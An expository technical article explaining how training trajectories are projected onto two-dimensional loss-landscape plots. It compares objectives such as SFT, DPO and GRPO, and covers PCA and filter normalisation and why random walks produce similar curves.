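# Projecting training trajectories onto a two-dimensional loss landscape to compare training objectives

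## What it would mean for two objectives to train a network in the same way

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes in small steps until the network performs its task well. Researchers often save these numbers at intervals during training, project them onto a two-dimensional plane, and draw them as a line across a contour map of the network's error. They may train one network in two ways and conclude that the two ways are the same if the lines run together, or different if the lines separate. That conclusion depends a good deal on how they choose the plane and on what they mean by "the same", which can refer to at least four different claims.

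### Parameters, objectives and landscapes

A network's parameter vector is the list of all its trainable numbers. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, a list of three marks a point in three-dimensional space, and a list of a billion marks a point in a billion-dimensional space. A checkpoint is the parameter vector saved at one moment of training, and a trajectory is the sequence of checkpoints from one run.

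An objective is a function that assigns a single number to every parameter vector, and training tries to make that number as small (or, for some objectives, as large) as possible. A typical objective is the average error on a dataset. Its value is the loss. The gradient of the objective at a point lists the slope along every parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent computes the gradient, takes a step the opposite way, and repeats:

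$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameter vector, $L$ the objective and $h$ the step size. The full gradient over millions of examples takes too much computation, so in practice practitioners estimate it from a small random batch (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). The estimate is right on average but noisy at each step. Two runs on the same objective will therefore take different paths unless they start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order.

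A loss landscape treats the loss at each point in parameter space as a height. Petersen and Zech define it for a fixed network architecture, dataset and loss function, so changing the loss function changes the landscape even though the parameter space stays the same. A low point for one objective can lie halfway up a slope for the other, and a contour map drawn for one doesn't show the slopes of the other.

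### Four claims under one name

The strongest claim is that the two objectives have parallel gradients, which point in the same direction at every point of parameter space but may differ in length. A weaker claim is that the runs share a path, meaning that from one particular start they pass through the same points in the same order. The runs may also share an endpoint, either the same final parameter vector or, more loosely, the same region of low loss. Finally, the trained networks may share a function, meaning that they give the same output for every input, whatever their parameters.

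Parallel gradients lead to a shared path from any starting point if the steps are infinitely small. This idealised motion is called gradient flow, $\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)$, and gradient descent approximates it. In the simplest case, one loss is the other multiplied by a positive constant $a$. *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (2025) gives a short proof that if $\theta(t)$ solves the original flow, then $\theta(at)$ solves the new one, so the point follows the same path $a$ times as fast. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) extends this to a positive multiplier that varies during the run, which changes the speed but not the path. If the multiplier shrinks fast enough, however, the rescaled time stays below a finite limit and the run covers only the first part of the path, so parallel gradients alone do not guarantee a shared endpoint.

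Parallel gradients are also rare. If a network assigns a probability $p$ to the correct answer of a single example, the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so maximising $p$ and maximising $\log p$ give parallel gradients everywhere. When each objective is summed over two examples, the logarithm divides each example's gradient by that example's own probability. This gives extra weight to whichever correct answer has the lower probability, so the gradients of the two sums generally point in different directions.

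A shared path from one start is weak evidence that two objectives have parallel gradients everywhere. For example, $L_1 = \tfrac12(x^2 + y^2)$ and $L_2 = \tfrac12(x^2 + 4y^2)$ both have their minimum at the origin, and from $(1, 0)$ both flows run straight along the horizontal axis to reach it. From $(1, 1)$, both flows still reach the origin, but the flow for $L_1$ follows the line $y = x$ while the flow for $L_2$ follows the curve $y = x^4$, so a shared endpoint does not require a shared path. One start with different paths is enough to show that the gradients are not parallel everywhere, but no single start can show that they are.

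Conversely, two runs that follow the same path reach the same endpoint only if they stop at the same point along it. If the architecture is the same, identical final parameters give an identical function. Runs that only end in the same low-loss region may compute different functions, because the loss is an average over a dataset. Two networks with equally low averages can disagree on individual examples, and the average does not limit how much they disagree on new inputs. A comparison based on such a region also has to specify which objective's loss is low there.

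Two training runs can also learn the same function but end at different parameter vectors. Petersen and Zech give the standard reason, which is that reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameter vector but leaves the function exactly the same. A layer of ten units has more than three million orderings.

### Why real optimisers complicate the picture

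The argument so far for parallel gradients assumes gradient flow. Actual training takes finite steps, so changing the scale of the objective can change the path. With step size 0.1, each step of gradient descent on $L_2$ multiplies $x$ by 0.9 and $y$ by 0.6, and the point moves smoothly towards the origin. Multiplying the objective by 4 changes these factors to 0.6 and −0.6, so the point crosses the valley at every step. Multiplying the original objective by 6 makes the factor for $y$ −1.4, and the run diverges. Dividing the step size by the same number undoes a constant multiplier, but a multiplier that varies from place to place would need a step size that varies to match.

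Momentum creates a second problem. It adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so the direction of travel depends on a weighted sum of all past gradients. Petersen and Zech compare this to a heavy ball rolling with friction, $m\ddot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta) - r\dot\theta$. Quadrupling the loss and measuring time in units half as long gives the same equation with half the friction. The ball on the quadrupled loss therefore overshoots more and follows a different route, even though the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction everywhere.

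When the multiplier between two objectives' gradients varies during a run, momentum can make their steps point in different directions. For example, at the first two points of a run, one objective might have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the other $(1, 0)$ and $(10, 10)$. The gradients are parallel at each point, so plain gradient descent would take its second step in the same direction for both. If momentum carries over half of the first gradient, the second steps point along $(1.5, 1)$ and $(10.5, 10)$, which are not parallel.

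Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of the gradient and divides each coordinate by the square root of a running average of that coordinate's squared gradients. A constant multiplier cancels almost exactly, so Adam is less sensitive to a change of scale than plain gradient descent. A varying multiplier does not cancel, because past gradients fade from the two averages at different rates. With Adam's default averaging rates, the second steps in the example above are proportional to $(1.00, 0.74)$ and $(0.81, 0.74)$. Even for a single objective, Adam generally leaves the gradient-flow path, because it rescales each coordinate separately and the change-of-clock argument allows only one multiplier for the whole vector.

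### Three objectives and one restriction

Most of the comparisons people care about concern the later training of language models, and four methods come up often. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to assign high probability to answers that someone has selected as good. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. LoRA is not an objective, and one can combine it with any of the other three.

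*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, puts the three objectives in a common form. Each objective's update is a weighted sum of the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities. The objectives differ in where the answers come from and how much weight each answer gets.

| Method | Where the answers come from | Weight on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed dataset of selected answers | Always 1 |
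| DPO | Pairs sampled in advance from the SFT model | Positive for the preferred answer, negative for the other; larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly |
| GRPO | Groups sampled from the model as it currently is | The score relative to the group average, plus a correction that holds the model near a reference |

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) accordingly describes GRPO as a reweighted variant of SFT. The algebra is right, but the shared form does not make the gradients parallel, because sums of different vectors with different weights can point in very different directions. GRPO also lacks a fixed landscape in the strict sense. Its formula compares the current model with the slightly older copy that produced the samples, and the *DeepSeekMath* algorithm updates that copy at every new batch, which changes the function to maximise.

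### DPO: a shared optimum and a different route

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to human comparisons of answers, then trains the language model to earn high reward without moving too far from a reference model. It maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of this problem:

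$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$ is the reference probability, scaled up or down according to the reward $r$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the question. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the question-only term cancels. This leaves a loss on preference pairs that is written entirely in the language model's probabilities and needs no separate reward model or sampling during training.

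The derivation shows that the two problems have the same solution, which is a set of answer probabilities, or a shared function in the terms used above. It does not show which parameter vector realises that function or what path training takes to reach that vector.

A small example, which can be worked by hand, shows that reinforcement learning and DPO can take different routes to the same optimum. Suppose a model chooses among three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 5, starting from equal probabilities, with $\beta = 1$, one adjustable score per answer, and unlimited preference data covering all pairs equally. Both methods have the same optimum, but the first exact gradient step changes the three scores in the ratio −2 : −1 : 3 under the reinforcement-learning objective and −2.2 : −0.8 : 3 under DPO. The steps differ because reinforcement learning uses the rewards themselves, while DPO uses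 preference probabilities, which barely change with further increases in reward once one answer is clearly better. The angle between the two steps is only about five degrees in this example, which has only three parameters, but the gradients are not parallel.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in general, that RLHF and DPO share a solution but differ in their optimisation trajectories and convergence rates. The two methods share a solution only if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the optimal policy. If the language model cannot represent the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and Shi and colleagues construct a case where it does strictly better. If the only failure is that the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least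 as well as RLHF.

Changing the data can bring the gradients closer. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a scheme for sampling answer pairs that makes the DPO gradient equal to a multiple of the RLHF gradient plus a second-order error. In the related theorem of Shi and colleagues, the multiplier varies by prompt, so the gradients line up for each prompt but may still disagree when summed over prompts, as with $p$ and $\log p$ above. The error can also grow large when rewards are large or the model fits them badly. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate the objectives more strictly in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, leaving DPO out of their account of policy-gradient methods on the ground that it replaces the expected-reward objective with another.

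### GRPO and SFT: equal under conditions

*S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives SFT from GRPO for a group containing one answer, with a reward of 1 and no KL term. The derivation also requires the answer to be the reference answer from the dataset, whereas GRPO normally samples answers from the model, and the weight on it to be the raw reward, whereas GRPO normally uses the reward relative to the group. People sometimes omit these last two conditions when they say that GRPO turns into SFT.

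Under these conditions, the quantity to maximise is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, the probability of the reference answer under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy. Near the older copy, this ratio is approximately $1 + \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. Only $\log \pi_\theta(y)$, the SFT objective, depends on $\theta$, so only that term affects the gradient. The exact gradient of the ratio is the SFT gradient multiplied by the ratio, so the two gradients are equal at the older copy and differ more as the ratio moves away from 1. If training has already raised the answer's probability by 10%, the gradient is 1.1 times the SFT gradient. Refreshing the copy after every update, as *DeepSeekMath* does, keeps the ratio at 1 and avoids this difference.

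The extra conditions matter because standard GRPO with one sample, a reward of 1 and no KL term does not train the model. Standard GRPO weights each answer by its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of one, the average equals the only reward, so the difference is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves more generally that the reward part of the gradient is zero whenever all the rewards in a group are equal, given the usual convention for a standard deviation of zero.

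The contrast with SFT is even clearer with an ordinary group. Suppose GRPO samples four answers and gives the one correct answer a reward of 1 and the rest 0. If it normalizes with the population standard deviation, the correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update pushes the model away from three of its own answers. SFT on the same question would use only the reference answer, which may not be among the four.

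## How a training run is placed on a plane

The algebra so far compares two objectives one step at a time, while a contour map with projected checkpoints shows whole training runs. The contours and the path are calculated separately, and readers who miss this can easily misread the map.

### The slice and the projection

A plane in parameter space needs a centre $c$, which is a parameter vector, and two directions $u$ and $v$, which are lists of numbers of the same length. Each point on the plane is then a complete network with the parameters $c + \alpha u + \beta v$. To draw the contours, a researcher lays a grid over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, builds the network at each grid point, runs it on a dataset and records the loss:

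$$f(\alpha, \beta) = L(c + \alpha u + \beta v)$$

Plotting a slice of the loss landscape takes a lot of computation because a grid with $N$ points on each side needs $N^2$ evaluations of the network. In *GradVis*, the paper describing their plotting library, Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019) timed a 50-by-50 grid at 320 seconds and a 100-by-100 grid at 1,890 seconds. Evaluating each point on only part of the data saves time, but the contours then describe the loss on that part.

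The path needs a different calculation, because checkpoints generally lie off the plane. For each checkpoint $\theta_k$, the researcher plots the nearest point of the plane, its projection. If $u$ and $v$ are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they meet at a right angle, the coordinates are two dot products:

$$\alpha_k = (\theta_k - c)\cdot u, \qquad \beta_k = (\theta_k - c)\cdot v$$

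If they are not orthonormal, dot products put the checkpoint in the wrong place. The researcher has to find the nearest point by least squares, which means solving two equations in two unknowns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u\cdot u & u\cdot v \\ u\cdot v & v\cdot v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_k \\ \beta_k\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}(\theta_k - c)\cdot u \\ (\theta_k - c)\cdot v\end{pmatrix}$$

The projection leaves a residual, $r_k = \theta_k - c - \alpha_k u - \beta_k v$, which is perpendicular to the plane. For orthonormal directions, Pythagoras's theorem therefore gives $|\theta_k - c|^2 = \alpha_k^2 + \beta_k^2 + |r_k|^2$. If the residual is three times as long as the distance visible on the map, the map accounts for only a tenth of the squared distance from the centre. In *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks*, Moustafa, Kummer and colleagues (2025)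 prefer the pair of directions that leaves the smaller residual. Reporting the residual for every checkpoint is useful because a plane can fit the end of a run closely and the middle badly.

### The contour under a checkpoint is not its loss

The contour under a plotted checkpoint gives the loss of the projected point, which is a network that the run probably never visited. This loss can differ greatly from the checkpoint's own, even with only three parameters. For example, if the loss is $L = \tfrac12(x^2 + y^2 + 100z^2)$, the plane is $z = 0$ and the checkpoint is at $(1, 1, 0.5)$, then the loss is 1 at the projected point but 13.5 at the checkpoint. If the valley floor lies at $z = 0.5$ instead, so that the last term is $100(z - 0.5)^2$, the loss is 13.5 at the projected point and 1 at the checkpoint.

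The documentation of *loss-landscape-anim*, an open-source plotting tool, gives a real example of the second kind. It shows the paths of four optimisers that started from the same parameters, drawn along the same two random directions. When the plane is centred on the endpoint of the Adam run, the run that used RMSprop (another common optimiser) appears to head for higher loss, although it ended at a lower loss than Adam. A second picture uses the same directions but is centred on the RMSprop endpoint, so it shows the landscape along a parallel plane. Moving the centre shifts every path by the same amount without changing its shape, but it can change the contours completely.

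Three-dimensional plots make the problem harder to notice. *GradVis* sets the path's height to the loss at the projected points, so the path always lies on the surface, regardless of the checkpoints' true losses. Colouring each plotted point by its checkpoint's true loss would reveal any difference but would require one extra loss evaluation per checkpoint.

### Choosing the directions

Everything else depends on $u$ and $v$. These are the common choices:

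| Directions | Networks that lie exactly on the plane | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two random directions | The centre | Almost all movement disappears |
| Start to end, plus a random direction | Start and end | The path looks straight |
| Start to end, plus the direction of greatest remaining variance | Start and end | Less total variance than PCA can retain |
| Through three chosen networks | All three | Other checkpoints may lie far away |
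| PCA of one run | The centre, if it is a checkpoint | Fits that run and no other |
| PCA of several runs together | The centre, if it is a checkpoint | Runs that move further count for more |

Random directions capture very little of a training run's movement because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost certainly close to perpendicular. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, give the expected absolute cosine between two random vectors as roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ for $n$ parameters. For ten million parameters this is 0.00025, so a run that moves 100 units moves about 0.025 units along a typical random direction. A random plane keeps on average a fraction $2/n$ of the run's squared distance, or two parts in ten million.

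When Li and colleagues drew a run on a random plane, they had to zoom in enormously to see any movement, and the path looked like a random walk. Chatzimichailidis and colleagues similarly found that the path of LeNet, a small image classifier, barely left its starting position on a noisy, rather flat surface. Less of the movement is lost when a network has fewer parameters, because $2/n$ is larger. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) compares PCA and random planes for networks that learn control tasks. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the random plane compressed the range of the loss and flattened the slope, but a channel of descent was still visible.

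### From start to end

An obvious direction that does capture movement is the one from the first checkpoint to the last. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, measured the loss along this straight line for seven kinds of model and found that it usually fell without meeting any significant obstacle. Training does not follow the line, however, so they added a second coordinate for the distance from it. If $u$ is the unit vector from start to end, the two coordinates are

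$$\alpha(t) = (\theta(t) - \theta_0)\cdot u, \qquad \beta(t) = |\theta(t) - \theta_0 - \alpha(t)\,u|$$

The second coordinate is a checkpoint's distance from the line, and the direction of that distance can differ from one checkpoint to the next. The graph is therefore not a plane in parameter space. Two checkpoints on opposite sides of the line appear at the same point on the graph if they have the same position along the line and are equally far from it.

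Goodfellow and colleagues added the loss by evaluating it along a separate line through each checkpoint and placing the results side by side. Each checkpoint lies on its own line, so the height under it is its actual loss, unlike in an ordinary slice. However, neighbouring strips of the surface can come from quite different parts of parameter space. The surfaces still revealed features that the straight line had missed. In one network, a low but steep obstacle kept training in a narrow canyon away from the line. In another, the line ran through a poor local minimum that training had stayed well away from.

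Goodfellow and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the shape of these paths, because in high dimensions even a random walk traces the same regular arc. The size of $\beta$ is more informative. For one network they trained on handwritten digits, the line accounted for at least two-thirds of the length of the parameter vector throughout the run.

Replacing the distance with a fixed random direction gives a true plane but brings back the earlier problem. Li and colleagues found that the random axis of such a plot captured orders of magnitude less of the path's variation than the start-to-end axis, so the path looked straight when it wasn't.

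A better second direction comes from the run itself. Memmesheimer and Klos (2026), in *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes*, who study networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, first remove the start-to-end component from every checkpoint:

$$d_k = \theta_k - \theta_0 - \big((\theta_k - \theta_0)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

The direction $v$ is then the one along which these remainders vary most. Dividing both coordinates by the distance from start to end puts the start at $(0, 0)$ and the end at $(1, 0)$. The starting and ending networks lie exactly on the plane, so the contours give their true losses if the dataset is the same. The plane retains no more of the run's total variance than the best plane could, which is usually acceptable if the endpoints are what matters.

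### Through three chosen networks

Any three networks that do not lie on one line define a plane. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) takes one of them, $w_1$, as the origin and uses the differences $w_2 - w_1$ and $w_3 - w_1$ as directions, after making the second perpendicular to the first. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) puts the origin at the average of the three networks and makes both directions unit length, which gives the same plane.

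When two runs share a starting point, the natural choice is the plane through that point and the two endpoints. If the plane's directions are orthonormal, the map shows the exact distances between these three points and the exact loss at each. The checkpoints in between were not used to choose the plane, so their distances and losses on the map are not guaranteed to be exact.

*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) adds the intermediate checkpoints by using least squares to approximate each one as a weighted combination of the three networks. The paper's formula leaves the three weights free, but only combinations whose weights sum to 1 lie on the plane. The paper also shows a t-SNE map, which arranges points so that near neighbours stay near each other, and cautions that it does not preserve larger distances. Because a t-SNE map does not correspond to a plane, no slice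 of the loss landscape can be drawn under it.

### PCA of one run

PCA finds the direction along which the checkpoints vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most after that, and so on. Li and colleagues apply it to a matrix whose rows are the differences between each earlier checkpoint and the final one:

$$M = [\theta_0 - \theta_n;\ \theta_1 - \theta_n;\ \ldots;\ \theta_{n-1} - \theta_n]$$

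Here $n$ is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The first two directions serve as $u$ and $v$, and the final checkpoint is the centre of the plot.

Differences can also be measured from a point other than the final checkpoint. *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (2026), which trains the resistances of an electrical circuit, measures them from the start, and *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) uses the average of the run. The choice can change the directions as well as the origin. Suppose a run has three checkpoints, and the first two lie at $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ relative to the last. Measured from the last, 99% of the squared distance is horizontal. Many PCA routines, however, first subtract the average row. Given the matrix $M$ for this run, such a routine would find no horizontal spread and return the vertical axis as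 the main direction.

PCA also gives every saved checkpoint equal weight, so saving more of them late in training makes the plane reflect the late phase more. Processing the checkpoints before PCA can change the plane even more. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) took five consecutive checkpoints from late in the training of several language models and found the variance spread over several directions. When they replaced each checkpoint with an average of recent ones, a single direction explained more than 94% of the variance.

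### The small matrix that makes PCA feasible

Textbook PCA uses the covariance matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For ten million parameters it has $10^{14}$ entries, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Fortunately, a run with $T$ checkpoints needs only a $T \times T$ matrix. If the rows of $X$ are the checkpoints after subtracting the reference point, this smaller matrix is

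$$G = XX^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$$

Each entry is the dot product of two checkpoints. Suppose $q$ is an eigenvector of $G$, which means that $Gq = \lambda q$ for some number $\lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $X^\top$ gives

$$X^\top X\,(X^\top q) = \lambda\,(X^\top q)$$

So $X^\top q$ is an eigenvector of $X^\top X$, the large matrix, with the same eigenvalue $\lambda$. Zhou and colleagues write the resulting direction in parameter space as

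$$\hat u = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, x_i}{\left|\sum_i q_i\, x_i\right|}$$

Each principal direction is a weighted sum of the checkpoints. The share of the variance the plane explains is the sum of the two largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) uses the same shortcut on the differences between consecutive checkpoints, which measures variation in the steps rather than in the positions.

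The number of parameters hardly limits this method. Zhou and colleagues use it on models of up to 12 billion parameters, taking four averaged checkpoints at a time. But a high explained variance partly results from using so few checkpoints. For example, five checkpoints measured from their average can vary in at most four directions, so the best two must explain at least half of the variance.

### What Li and colleagues saw

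Li and colleagues made PCA the usual choice with their trajectory plots for VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with batch sizes of 128 and 8,192. Two dimensions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the paths.

Early in training, the paths tended to cross the loss contours at right angles, as they would in gradient descent without noise. Later, with small batches and weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero), the paths turned almost parallel to the contours and circled the solution. When the learning rate dropped, the random movement shrank, and the paths bent sharply as they fell into a nearby minimum.

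The kink is more convincing than most features of such pictures because its cause is known. The experimenters changed the learning rate at that moment. The percentages are less useful as a guide to other work, because they come from one small architecture on one dataset, and at the low end the picture omits more than half of the variation. A high percentage is not strong evidence that training was simple, since random walks can also produce one.

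### PCA of several runs

Two runs projected onto separate PCA planes cannot be overlaid. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, for example, trains networks to solve differential equations under two objectives, one that penalises violations of the equation and one that minimises an energy. In both cases, the first two principal directions explain more than 90% of the variance (79.7% and 12.5% for the equation-violation objective). But each run has its own principal directions, so the horizontal axes of the two plots are different directions in parameter space. The sign of a principal direction is also arbitrary, so a left bend in one plot and a right bend in the other might be the same movement.

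To plot several runs on the same axes, a researcher can use a joint plane. The researcher subtracts one shared reference point, such as a common starting model, from the checkpoints of all the runs, stacks the results in one matrix and computes one pair of directions from it. Using one run's PCA plane for two runs would also give them the same axes, but the directions would be computed without the second run, which could lie mostly off the plane.

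Joint PCA has a milder form of the same bias. If two runs have equally many checkpoints and one moves ten times as far as the other, the run that moves farther contributes roughly a hundred times as much squared distance and largely determines the plane. A single explained-variance figure would then mainly describe that run and hide a poor fit to the other, so each run needs separate residuals. Each objective also needs its own contours because the objectives define different loss landscapes on the shared plane.

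### Filter normalisation

Many loss-landscape plots rescale their directions by filter normalisation, which Li and colleagues introduced to compare how sharp different minima are. Without it, the comparison can mislead, because networks with weights of different sizes can compute the same function. In a network with the common ReLU activation, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But moving every weight by the same fixed amount then has little effect on the first layer and a large effect on the second, so the same function can look flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled.

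Li and colleagues found this effect in VGG-9. On a line between two solutions, the one that they had trained with small batches looked wide and the one from large batches looked sharp. Turning on weight decay reversed the picture, although small batches gave the lower test error both times. Their remedy is to take a random direction $d$ and rescale it filter by filter, where a filter is the group of weights that feeds one unit:

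$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{|d_{i,j}|}\,|\theta_{i,j}|$$

Here $i$ labels the layer and $j$ the filter. A step along the new direction changes each filter in proportion to its size. In plots that used these directions, sharper minima had higher test error.

Filter normalisation is more questionable when applied to a trajectory. Li and colleagues used normalised PCA directions in their path plots, and *GradVis* normalises after running PCA. Because each filter gets its own multiplier, normalisation changes the directions and the plane they span. The explained variance from PCA then no longer describes the plotted plane.

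Normalisation can also distort distances in the plot. Imagine a network with two filters of one weight each, whose sizes are 1 and 3. The directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ are perpendicular, but normalisation turns them into $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$, which meet at about 37 degrees. If the plot still draws them as perpendicular axes, the point at $(1, 0)$ appears 1.41 units from both $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. In parameter space, those distances are 2 and 6. A path that follows one axis and then the other turns by about 37 degrees in parameter space but by 90 degrees in the plot.

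*GradVis* solves for the coordinates instead of taking dot products, which finds the right point on the plane but does not remove this distortion. Comparing two runs also requires choosing which filter sizes to use, because the two endpoints' filters differ in size.

The scale of the axes matters most when researchers measure the projected path. For example, in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare a language-model training method that uses one loss throughout with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They report that the first method's projected path turns by a total of 58 degrees and the second's by 369. Stretching one axis would change both numbers, and neither includes turns in the discarded dimensions.

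### Curvature, learned planes and local planes

Some researchers have replaced PCA with directions based on the curvature of the loss. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) uses the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, which are eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Chatzimichailidis and colleagues use similar directions to plot trajectories. They distrust PCA because it produced a spiral for LeNet, as it would for a random walk with drift. Their directions show steep valley walls more clearly than PCA does. However, curvature at one point doesn't determine where a run goes, so the residual can still be large.

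Moustafa and colleagues keep PCA's goal but compute the plane differently. They start with two arbitrary directions and adjust them by gradient descent until the projected checkpoints are as close as possible to the originals. For one type of graph neural network, this reduced the average error on the Cora dataset from PCA's 298 to 215, and it also reduced the error on two other datasets. For another type, PCA was more accurate on Cora (1,887 against 2,141), but it took 49 seconds to compute the plane, while the learned method took 6.

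A learned plane can beat PCA in Moustafa and colleagues' comparison because they score planes by the sum of the absolute values of the residual, which PCA does not minimise. PCA minimises the total squared residual, and for a given centre no plane leaves a smaller one than exact PCA about that centre. The saving in memory is less important than it looks, because they compare their method with a version of PCA that builds the full covariance matrix, which exhausted 256 gigabytes of memory in one case. Using the $T \times T$ matrix instead would have avoided the problem.

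None of these methods puts all the checkpoints on the plane. In *Loss landscape visualization 1*, Liu (2026) still uses PCA for the map and each checkpoint's position on it, but takes the heights from small local planes, each centred on an actual checkpoint. The two directions of a local plane are the run's velocity (the change in parameters over the last $k$ steps) and its acceleration (the change in that velocity). The height at any spot on the map is a weighted average over the local planes, with weights proportional to $\exp(-\text{dist}^2/2\sigma^2)$, so nearby checkpoints count most.

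Liu tried the method on small networks that learn functions of one variable, such as $x^2$ and $\sin x$, to study plateaus, where the loss stops falling for a while. marimo's interactive version, *Loss Landscape Visualization*, also cuts off extreme losses, so regions of very high loss look flatter than they are. The blended surface follows the losses near the run more closely than an ordinary slice can, but it is not a slice of the landscape along any plane. Where a path crosses the same point on the map twice at different losses, the surface's height is between those losses and may match neither checkpoint.

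## What a random walk looks like in the same kind of plot

If a random walk produces the same picture as a training run, we can learn little about training from the picture. This comparison became necessary when Lorch (2016), in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, found a pattern but could not explain it. Lorch trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, saved 1,000 or 2,000 checkpoints per run, and plotted the top 12 principal components in pairs and triples. In every run whose test loss fell in the usual way, the first component rose steadily throughout, while the second rose and then fell, usually peaking around the halfway point. The pattern held for different optimisers and settings.

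Some of the other components traced circles or Lissajous curves, the looping figures that appear when one oscillation is plotted against another. Lorch suggested these might reflect a real oscillation, because gradient descent with momentum behaves near a minimum like a set of coupled, damped oscillators. Two years later, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) that random walks produce the same curves without momentum, a minimum or a loss function.

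### From random steps to cosines

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step, $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$. The steps are independent and have no preferred direction, and for simplicity their average squared length is 1. If the $n$ positions are the rows of a matrix $X$ and the steps are the rows of $R$, the whole walk is one equation:

$$SX = R, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & & & \\ -1 & 1 & & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & \\ & & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

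Row $t$ of this equation reads $x_t - x_{t-1} = \xi_t$. Solving for the positions gives $X = S^{-1}R$. PCA then subtracts the average position, which amounts to multiplying by a centring matrix $C$. The small matrix of dot products between checkpoints becomes

$$G = C\,S^{-1} R R^\top S^{-\top} C \;\approx\; C\,(S^\top S)^{-1} C$$

The approximation on the right holds when the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps. Independent steps are then almost perpendicular to each other, so $RR^\top$, the table of their dot products, is close to the identity matrix. $G$ therefore barely depends on the random steps, so all such walks produce almost the same plot.

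The matrix $S^\top S$ has 2 along its diagonal and −1 on either side, except that the last diagonal entry is 1. This makes it nearly circulant. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, and the eigenvectors are always waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use a theorem to show that the mismatch in the corners stops mattering as the matrix grows, so the eigenvectors of $G$ approach waves too.

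A strictly circulant matrix would describe a walk that returned to its start, and its waves would complete whole cycles. The waves of an open walk complete half-cycles, which follow from an exact result in Moore and Ahmed (2017), *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, a study of influenza evolution. For lists of numbers that sum to zero, the inverse of $G$ is the matrix with −1 beside the diagonal and 2 along it, except for a 1 in both corners. Take a cosine with $k$ half-cycles, $f(t) = \cos(\pi k (t - \tfrac12)/n)$. The addition formula for cosines gives

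$$-f(t-1) + 2f(t) - f(t+1) = 2\big(1 - \cos(\pi k/n)\big)\, f(t)$$

At the two ends, $f(0) = f(1)$ and $f(n+1) = f(n)$, which accounts for the 1s in the corners. The cosine is therefore an exact eigenvector, and the matching eigenvalue of $G$ is the reciprocal:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\big(1 - \cos(\pi k/n)\big)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

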